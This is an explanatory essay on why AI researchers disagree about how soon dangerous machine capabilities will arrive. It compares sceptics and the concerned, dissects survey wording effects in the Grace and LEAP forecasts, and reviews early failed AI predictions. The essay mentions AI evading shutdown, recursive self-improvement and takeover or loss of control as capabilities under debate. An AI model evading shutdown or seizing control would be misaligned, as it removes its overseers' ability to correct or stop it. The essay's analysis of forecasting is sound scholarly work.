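# Why AI researchers disagree about whether dangerous machine capabilities are near, and how to judge the dispute

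## The two views and what divides them

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how soon machines will have abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and about how dangerous those machines would be. People with the same training and standing are on opposite sides. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio are deeply concerned about the risks. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

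The dispute reached the general public around 2015. At about that time, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen joked on Twitter that opinion on AI had gone straight from horror at how little the field had achieved to horror at how much. Both complaints had a basis. Funders and the public had lost interest in AI twice, in the mid-1970s and from the late 1980s to the early 1990s, after researchers failed to keep their promises. The field calls these periods AI winters. Then Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said publicly that AI worried them. People who had heard for thirty years that AI achieved too little had good reason to be suspicious of the new complaint that it was achieving too much.

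### The terms of the dispute

Dangerous capabilities are abilities that would let an AI system cause very large harm or help someone else cause it. Examples are carrying out expert-level cyberattacks, helping with mass-casualty weapons, evading shutdown, and automating AI research. Automating AI research is included because it might bring on the other abilities sooner. This loop, in which AI builds better AI, is called recursive self-improvement.

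Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as skilled people across most mental work, though definitions vary a good deal. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by people on both sides of the dispute, defines a demanding version, "strong AGI", as systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence is a further step, AI far more capable than the best people at virtually every mental task.

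A system can have a dangerous capability without being an AGI, let alone a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligent AI, but still thinks the attempt can do damage. So even a good argument that superintelligence is impossible doesn't rule out most of the dangerous capabilities on the list.

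The sceptics are the researchers and forecasters who think dangerous capabilities are not near, whatever they think of the distant future. The concerned think such capabilities may be near, and that warnings of catastrophe or machine takeover should be taken seriously. Some well-known people fit neither description, because how soon capabilities will arrive and how dangerous they will be are separate questions.

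### How soon, and how dangerous

When a system will have a given capability is a separate question from how likely great harm would be once it existed, allowing for safeguards, defenders with AI of their own, and people's power to switch it off. Trends in test results help predict the date, but they are much less useful for judging the danger, which depends on what the system would aim to do and who could stop it.

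People in the debate often answer the question of whether superintelligence would be dangerous with evidence about when it might arrive, or vice versa. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had argued in the book *Superintelligence* that superintelligent machines could be a threat to humanity. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni replied by polling other AI researchers on when superintelligence might arrive, and presented the results as a refutation. His critics answered in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had not addressed Bostrom's explanation of the threat, which had made the book influential. They had a point, because even if every expert expected superintelligence to be fifty years away, the poll would not show whether it would be safe.

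Pairing a near or distant date with a grave or slight danger gives four positions, and each has prominent holders.

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks the capabilities are near and the danger is grave. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts a recursive self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and the group expects most means of controlling AI to fail as systems become superhuman. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is in the same camp but commits less to a date. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in November, in *AI #195*, that AIs capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year, but that they also might not. A person can belong to this camp and still think disaster unlikely in any given year.

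Andreessen expects powerful AI soon but sees little to fear, so he is neither a sceptic nor one of the concerned. In a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words, covered by Fortune (2023), he likened the fear of AI to a "moral panic" and promised that the technology would improve everything people care about. Fortune added that AI is core to many of the start-ups in which he invests. According to *The 80-Year Overnight Success* (2026), a summary of a later interview, he now believes that AI is "working" and counts recursive self-improvement among its four breakthroughs. That development excites him, though it is the one that most frightens the AI Futures Project.

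Others think the danger is grave but its date is distant or unknown. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, had compared worry about evil superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that a long-term risk "can still be cause for immediate concern". The philosopher Toby Ord declines to give a date. He argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will begin to transform the world, because the evidence cannot pin it down, and that sensible plans have to cover both early and late arrival. Ord counts as one of the concerned because the date may be near. Someone sure that the danger was real but two generations away would count as a sceptic.

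LeCun doesn't expect dangerously capable AI to arrive soon, or AI to pose a great danger. In Seoul in October 2026, he called AI takeover science fiction, according to a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026). He said that today's systems mostly replay knowledge people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software, and that progress will come gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful machine can appear overnight. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, agrees on the main point. In an interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he attributes to Hinton the argument that scientists have worked out how the brain learns, that engineers can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and that the copies, by pooling what they learn, will grow exponentially into a superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

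Calling a capability "dangerous" also involves a value judgement. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and pass it by 2050, ending human dominance, and he welcomed them as humanity's heirs. A worried reader could accept all of his forecasts and disagree only about whether the outcome would be good.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not fit neatly into the four positions. They are the computer scientists who wrote the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They class AI with electricity and the internet, as a transformative technology that people still adopt and steer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving rapidly, but they expect delays because people and organisations change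 more slowly. A drug that AI discovers in a week must still go through years of clinical trials. "How soon?" can therefore refer to two dates, when a capability appears in the laboratory and when it has effects outside. The gap between them is likely to be long for medicine but may be much shorter for cyberattacks, since an attacker needs no regulator's approval. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want society to build resilience because they expect highly capable models to be widely available.

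The answers are not always independent. In a joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with their opponents that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed within a decade. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that their framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. They would therefore have to reconsider their calm about the danger if they turned out to be wrong about the speed.

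### Alexander's case that the sides were close

In the spring of 2015, several journalists described the dispute as celebrities against experts. In a typical article, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng spoke for people who build AI for a living and saw no "realistic path" from current work to the disasters that Musk and Hawking feared. The blogger Scott Alexander thought this account was wrong. His *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) began by listing eminent researchers who did take the risk seriously, including Russell, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. He then argued that comparing lists of famous names missed the point, because the press's "skeptics" and "believers" hardly disagreed.

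Skeptics in the press kept repeating that AI was nowhere near human level, with no obvious path to it, and that calls to ban AI research were foolish. Alexander began his argument by accepting both claims and saying that the leaders of the AI risk movement accepted them too.

Fear of AI in 2015 did not come from a belief that it was about to arrive. In a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, AI researchers gave on average an even chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Bostrom himself expected it significantly later, as did Luke Muehlhauser, the outgoing director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that worked on the risk. In a collection of past predictions assembled by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, people who were worried about AI did not generally name earlier years than others did.

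Last, Alexander looked at longer statements by the supposed skeptics. LeCun wanted precautionary measures and guidelines even for a very unlikely and very distant AI uprising, and compared them to the bioethics panels that met before genetic engineering was in wide use. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought that even a small chance of such scenarios justified "investing time and effort to be proactive". Alexander concluded that the two camps still differed "about when we should start preparing". Even there he found little disagreement, since both wanted a few bright people to work on the early problems and no one to panic.

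The argument is logically sound, since a person can think a danger is distant and still want work on it to begin today, as people do with pensions and sea walls. The evidence that the two sides agree is weaker. Alexander included only researchers with strong statements on record, so his list proves that such people existed but gives little indication of how common they were. His two conciliatory quotations from the other side are too few to show what that side generally thought. He also conceded that the sides differed seriously over urgency, mostly because they disagreed about a "hard takeoff", a jump in AI ability so quick that nobody could prepare after it had begun.

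Part of the agreement has since broken down. In 2015, according to Alexander, nobody serious wanted to restrain AI research. By October 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had raised fears of losing control, a debate about slowing development had followed, and LeCun was in Seoul arguing against a slowdown. A July 2025 workshop did produce a result similar to Alexander's. Several authors from both sides spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Yet in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) spent a whole section explaining why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find. The two groups could share a forecast for the next few years and support many of the same policies while expecting quite different worlds afterwards.

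### Whether early work is wasted

The sceptics' reply to Alexander is that preparing early has drawbacks. Ng wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" when they should have been attending to the jobs that AI would displace. LeCun pointed to another drawback when he wrote in 2013 that "hype killed AI four times in the last five decades", and talk of world-ending machines is a kind of hype. The sums at stake were small, however. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, alongside a single gift of $10 million from Musk. Ng's complaint about diverted money was therefore weak at the time,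 but he had a stronger case that attention was being diverted.

Ord, who is on the concerned side, stated the objection most carefully in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He observed that people are "nearsighted" about time, because they see a threat less clearly the further off it is. Somebody who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have achieved more than research, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

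Ord still thought some work gains from an early start, including choosing the right direction, acquiring skills, and recruiting people who will do the research when its shape is clearer. He suggested that an hour of recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later labour. Even if nine-tenths of that labour goes to waste, an early hour of recruitment is worth ten hours of late, well-aimed research, whereas an early hour of the research itself is worth less than a tenth of an hour. Ord also allowed for some early technical research, to find out whether the risk was credible and to win over academics who would otherwise ignore it.

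Alexander's conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form. Early preparation can be useful, but much of what people would naturally do first may not be. How much to discount early work also depends on when the dangerous capability will arrive. Ord assumed a wait of some 25 to 35 years, long enough for researchers to learn much more about what work is needed. If the capability is three years away, a researcher who waits to learn more gains little and may run out of time. Alexander tried to argue about when to start preparing without settling when AI would arrive, but the right time to start depends on the arrival date.

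### The position in late 2026

Those concerned about dangerous capabilities now talk of them arriving within years, rather than the decades they talked of in 2015. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, claimed in September 2026 that employees there "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The sceptics have split. LeCun and Jordan still call the prospect science fiction, while others accept that capabilities are rising fast but doubt the concerned side's other claims. Williams (2026) speaks for this second group in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He writes that its best arguments are against the speed and scale of change that the concerned expect, but not the direction. An outsider can judge between these views in seven steps.

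1. Fix the question, since people who name different dates are often forecasting different events.
2. Check what AI researchers promised in earlier decades and what followed.
3. Work out how much a slow past should lower the odds of a fast few years.
4. Score the recent forecasts of both sides.
5. Weigh the people speaking, by their expertise, their incentives and the way they came to be in the debate.
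6. Find what would change each side's mind.
7. Test both views against the evidence of 2026.

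## Fix the question before comparing answers

When forecasters give a date for powerful AI, one may mean the arrival of a system that can do any office job, another the arrival of a system that can also plumb a bathroom, and a third the point when such systems transform the economy. In surveys, the same AI researchers can seem bold or cautious, alarmed or calm, depending on how the question is worded.

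### Two dates for almost the same event

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2025, reports one of the largest of these surveys. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals.

Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concerned feasibility rather than adoption, and both excluded work such as jury service, where being human is an inherent advantage. In the combined answers, HLMI had an even chance of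 being feasible by 2047, and full automation not until 2116.

These dates should nearly coincide. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Respondents put full automation 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point to differences in what came before each question. Before answering about full automation, people had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Picturing the hardest case first may well have led them to give later dates. Only people asked the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A sceptic who quotes 2116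 and a concerned researcher who quotes 2047 can both be citing the same survey accurately.

The form of the question also affected the answers. For every question about dates, the survey randomly gave each respondent one of two forms. One asked how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other asked for the probability within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. People who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040, while people who named probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers in either form. Because the forms were assigned at random, the wording almost certainly caused the difference. The headline date of 2047 combines answers from both forms.

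That date also comes from an average and doesn't imply a consensus. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. If one researcher is sure HLMI will arrive in exactly ten years and another is sure it will take more than a century, their average reaches 50% in the tenth year, although neither thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI by then.

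### Four wordings for the worst outcome

The same survey asked about catastrophe in four ways. One question asked all respondents to assume that HLMI would one day exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome got at least a 10% chance from 38% of respondents. Each person also answered one of three more direct questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The share giving at least 10% was 47% when the question was about future AI advances in general, 51% when it was about people's inability to control advanced AI, and 41% when it covered only the next hundred years.

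Only some of these differences make sense. A disaster within a century can't be more likely than a disaster at any time, so it makes sense that 41% is lower than 47%. But losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it should not be rated as more likely than AI-caused extinction in general. The four-point gap there may be due to chance, because different people answered the two questions. The nine-point gap between 38% and 47% is too large to be explained by chance.

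It also weakens one common criticism of the survey. The organisers invited roughly 20,000 researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions took the perspective of people who believe in existential risk, and objected that some assume HLMI will be built. If that assumption had inflated the answers, the question containing it should have produced the most alarming result, but it produced the least alarming one.

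Dietterich's broader complaint, that asking about extinction may itself promote the idea, is harder to dismiss. Comparing the four versions of the question cannot test it because all four mention extinction. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies to critics in its *FAQ* by stressing how similar the four results were, with a median of 5% on three versions and 10% on the other. This similarity is good evidence that no single phrase produced the result, but weaker evidence that researchers would have come up with 5% unprompted.

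Changing the format of the answer can have a far larger effect than changing a phrase. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. When they answered in percent, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of events such as a lightning strike as a guide, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

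That comparison changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more, though both probably mattered. Few people asked for a percentage think of writing 0.00001, and a list of rare accidents encourages people to give tiny numbers. Most members of the public probably have no stable figure in mind. AI researchers have thought about the subject more, but they too answered in percentages, so some of their 5% could come from the format.

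Two results may not be comparable even when one survey borrows its question from the other. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees answered a version of the 2023 extinction question before an event at Harvard. Their median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. The attendees had chosen to come, ticked a band instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. The organisers had also added a qualification about "unimpeded" AI development. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

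### The panel and its definition of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people forecasting questions every month. It began in June 2025 and should continue through 2028. At launch it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. The largest group of experts works on policy, so a forecast from "LEAP experts" is not a forecast from AI researchers alone.

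The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. In April and May 2026, panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. They also gave the year in which they expected this to happen, if it happened at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80%. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

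| Term | What machines must be able to do | Cost and availability | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues, asked in 2023) | Every task, better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers; feasible, even if nobody has built it | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues, asked in 2023) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers; feasible, even if nobody has built it | 2116 |
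| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, asked in 2026) | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 for experts, if it comes before 2100 |

The "if" in the last row is easy to drop, and the institute's own heading leaves it out: "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Experts gave 2050 an even chance only on the assumption that AGI arrives this century, which they thought 80% likely. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. They put the chance by 2065, on the same assumption, at 75%, which makes 60% overall. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s, several years later than the heading suggests. This is only approximate, because medians taken from different questions do not multiply exactly.

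LEAP's target also looks easier than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and allows a higher price. Yet its median is three years later, even though the panel answered after two and a half more years of progress. This doesn't show that experts had grown more cautious, because the panel has different members and forecasts the year in which a majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists, which may come some time after AGI itself. The panel is also an odd choice of judge, because it is due to finish in 2028, decades before most of its members expect that agreement.

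Even the definition is not entirely fixed. A footnote to the same article describes AGI as a commercial system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile. Other surveys use different standards. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts, counts a system as AGI if it is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

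### A vote share that looked like a probability

An earlier LEAP question had a more instructive flaw. In 2025 the panel read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" progress scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days and develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" scenario, it is a capable assistant that rarely produces good new ideas about difficult problems. The "moderate" scenario falls in between. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

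The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it had not asked the experts for that probability. One panellist might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to be easily impressed and vote for "rapid". Another might think there is a 23% chance of a leap so obvious that everyone votes for "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both can reasonably give 23% as the share of votes they expect "rapid" to receive, even though the first sees almost no chance of rapid progress and the second sees nearly one chance in four.

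Outside critics pointed out the error in November 2025, and the institute had reworded its report by early December. The report now describes the 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid description. The spring 2026 AGI question avoids the problem by asking how likely a majority is, so its 80% is a probability, though it is the probability of a vote's outcome.

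Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots make coffee and unload dishwashers in some homes. Someone who expected no progress had no lower option. One of the report's authors answered that respondents were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. That is a fair defence of the vote, but it means we cannot tell from the answers who expected those robots and who expected no progress. The same author mentioned that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened, so part of the apparent disagreement about 2030 was about what AI could already do in 2025.

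### What researchers worry about and what they want

Other surveys collect researchers' opinions instead of forecasts. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They invited 99,516 authors of AI papers, of whom 7.6% started the questionnaire, and analysed 4,260 responses. In answer to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

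A member of the team presented the result under the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered that the survey suggests they are not. This goes too far, because the question shows only what people worry about most. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% but is certain of a flood of disinformation could sensibly name the disinformation. The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers, since it counted worries about "alignment and control", another 4%, separately.

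The two surveys agree fairly well on what worries researchers most. When Grace and colleagues listed eleven troubling scenarios, the spread of false information came top, with 86% of respondents thinking it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Machine takeover was not among the top five. Answers to the open question also show that few researchers think first of extinction when nobody prompts them, which lends some support to Dietterich's complaint. Those answers don't show how researchers view the risk now, since they were answering in June and July 2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that this was before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

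*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) took a different approach and gave almost the opposite impression. In interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But the interviewers raised the subject themselves, the group was small and prominent, and people can rank a risk among the most severe without it being their greatest worry. Neither the 3% nor the 80% measures the share of AI researchers who are worried.

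Even a lopsided survey result may not answer a reader's question. In a survey of 475 AAAI members that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The respondents were judging one route to AGI and gave no date, so the result doesn't show whether they expected AGI soon.

Survey results also depend on who counts as an expert. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of AI practitioners took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts in a Pew Research Center survey. Of the researchers who responded to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% said that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks. A journalist could describe the profession as pessimistic or optimistic by choosing which survey to cite.

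The latest dispute of this kind is about slowing AI development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, only 35% preferred slower progress, while 27% preferred the current speed and 39% preferred faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two results measure different things. The 2023 survey asked which pace of AI progress over five years would make respondents most optimistic. The newer figure concerns frontier work and combines those who would slow it with those who would stop it, so it could count someone who wants a six-month delay together with someone who wants a permanent ban. A reader would need to see the exact question,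 the list of people invited and the response rate before calling this a trend.

Petitions need even more care. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Someone can want these tools to exist without wanting to slow development, so a signature is not a vote for a slowdown. A petition also leaves out the colleagues who read it and chose not to sign.

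### Turning "dangerous AI is near" into a question

A sceptic and a concerned researcher could argue for years over the claim that dangerous AI is near, and both could feel vindicated at the end. "Dangerous" covers many abilities, and "near" could mean two years or twenty. To hold both people to their views, someone has to name a capability, a test, a date and a judge. For cyberattacks, the result might look like this:

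- **Capability:** breaking into a well-defended company network without human help.
- **Test:** independent engineers build a practice network modelled on a mid-sized company, keep its software up to date, and hire a professional security team to defend it. The AI system starts from outside, with 72 hours and a computing budget of $10,000. It passes if it copies a marked file from the best-protected server in at least five of ten attempts.
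- **Date:** 31 December 2028.
- **Judge:** three security specialists, one chosen by each side and the third by the other two, who agree now to serve until the date and to publish their reasons.

The two researchers then each estimate the probability that the judges will certify a pass by that date. They should give it both as a percentage and as "1 in X", since a person whose two answers differ widely hasn't yet formed a view. Asking for the probability by the end of 2027 and by the end of 2030 also helps, because it shows whether they disagree about the ability itself or only about its timing.

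If the sceptic says 10% and the concerned researcher says 70%, they disagree about the capability, and the result will favour one of them. If both say 60%, they agree about the capability and must be arguing about something else, perhaps how much harm it would do. They would not have seen that agreement by debating the original claim.

Even this question can be misread in two ways. The first is to take the absence of a pass as proof that AI cannot pass. Perhaps nobody paid for the test, or developers kept their strongest systems out of it, or safeguards made a capable system refuse to attack. The two sides can limit this problem by agreeing in advance who will pay, which developers must take part and whether safeguards will be off, and by cancelling the question if those conditions are not met.

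The second mistake is to treat a pass as proof that catastrophe is near. Success in half the attempts on one practice network would not show how attacks fare against defenders with equally good AI, or whether a system would attack without instructions. It would provide no evidence about biological weapons or evading shutdown. If the concerned researcher believes that real disasters will follow, that belief needs a separate question, such as whether cyberattacks carried out mainly by AI will cause at least $10 billion of damage in a single year before 2030.

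## Check what was promised and what followed

Sceptics often say that AI has always overpromised. They can usually name a famous forecast that failed, but one failure does not show a consistent pattern. Testing the claim requires finding the original wording of each forecast, checking whether its deadline has passed, and asking whether the forecaster was typical of the field. The relevant forecasts date from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, to the early 1990s, when its second boom had ended.

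### The forecasts of 1957 to 1970

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, made the best-known forecasts. Simon presented them in a November 1957 banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech at length.

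The chess forecast is easy to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The other three are harder to score, because nobody had agreed who would decide whether a theorem was "important" or a piece of music good enough. In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That assessment is hard to accept for chess, because he had named both the achievement and the date.

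Simon had little evidence to go on in 1957. He warned his audience that successful programs of the kind he was describing were "still very few". One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another found proofs of theorems, and another played "a pretty fair game of checkers".

In his most quoted forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) points out that the sentence comes from a passage about comparative advantage, the economic principle by which a lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because the lawyer's time is worth more in court. In the same way, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest lead, such as handling rough terrain, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service.

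Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting anything like HLMI. Muehlhauser is right about the economics, since HLMI would do every task more cheaply than people, and Simon expected people to remain the better choice for some work. But Simon began the sentence with "Technologically" and put no limit on what machines would be able to do. That part of his forecast failed, though the part about jobs did much better. Langlois (2002) judges in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that the predictions in Simon's essay "hold up remarkably well".

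Marvin Minsky, another founder, was also optimistic. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He died in 2016. Because he said "may", that forecast can't be strictly wrong, but in 1967 he was convinced that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved".

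The mathematician I. J. Good gave dates and margins of error, so we can track how his forecasts slipped. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it came within the next century. That meant about 1979, with a range from 1972 to 1989. He added that such a machine could design a better one and set off an "explosion", the same recursive self-improvement that worries some researchers today. In 1962 he put the explosion in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved from 1979 to 1994, which put the goal 24 years away instead of 20, although the later target was also somewhat harder.

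| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Date implied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Did not happen |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work that a man can do | 1980 | Did not happen |
| Good, 1962 | Machines tackle the hardest problems of science and set off an explosion in its progress | 1978 | Did not happen |
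| Minsky, 1967 | Few parts of the intellect remain beyond machines | Within a generation, so roughly the 1990s | Did not happen |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Did not happen |

The table omits an even more extravagant forecast because it is probably not genuine. In a November 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and later said that Darrach had made the quotation up.

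Minsky's denial would not be enough by itself, because he had good reason to disown the remark. But Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. The quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed. He later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him saying so is from 1981. The 1967 forecast is safer to hold against him.

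### How typical the optimists were

Some of Simon and Minsky's most respected contemporaries did not share their optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth workshop. He said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single part had a simple job. Writing in 1963 about machines becoming smarter than people and taking over, he thought that "this bridge is a long way in the future", if anyone ever had to cross it.

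At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, made the optimists argue their case. McCarthy told him his general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Minsky then offered to bet that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could be programmed to read printed letters faster than a person. He also thought it possible, though doubtful, that the same machine with more memory could be as intelligent as a human in fairly broad areas. "These are nice bets," Pierce replied, "but how long do we have to wait?" A Samsung phone of 2015 was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

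Muehlhauser notes that most early AI papers gave no opinion on how fast the field would move, and that doubters may have had less reason to write about it. A 1972 survey provides better evidence. Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later.

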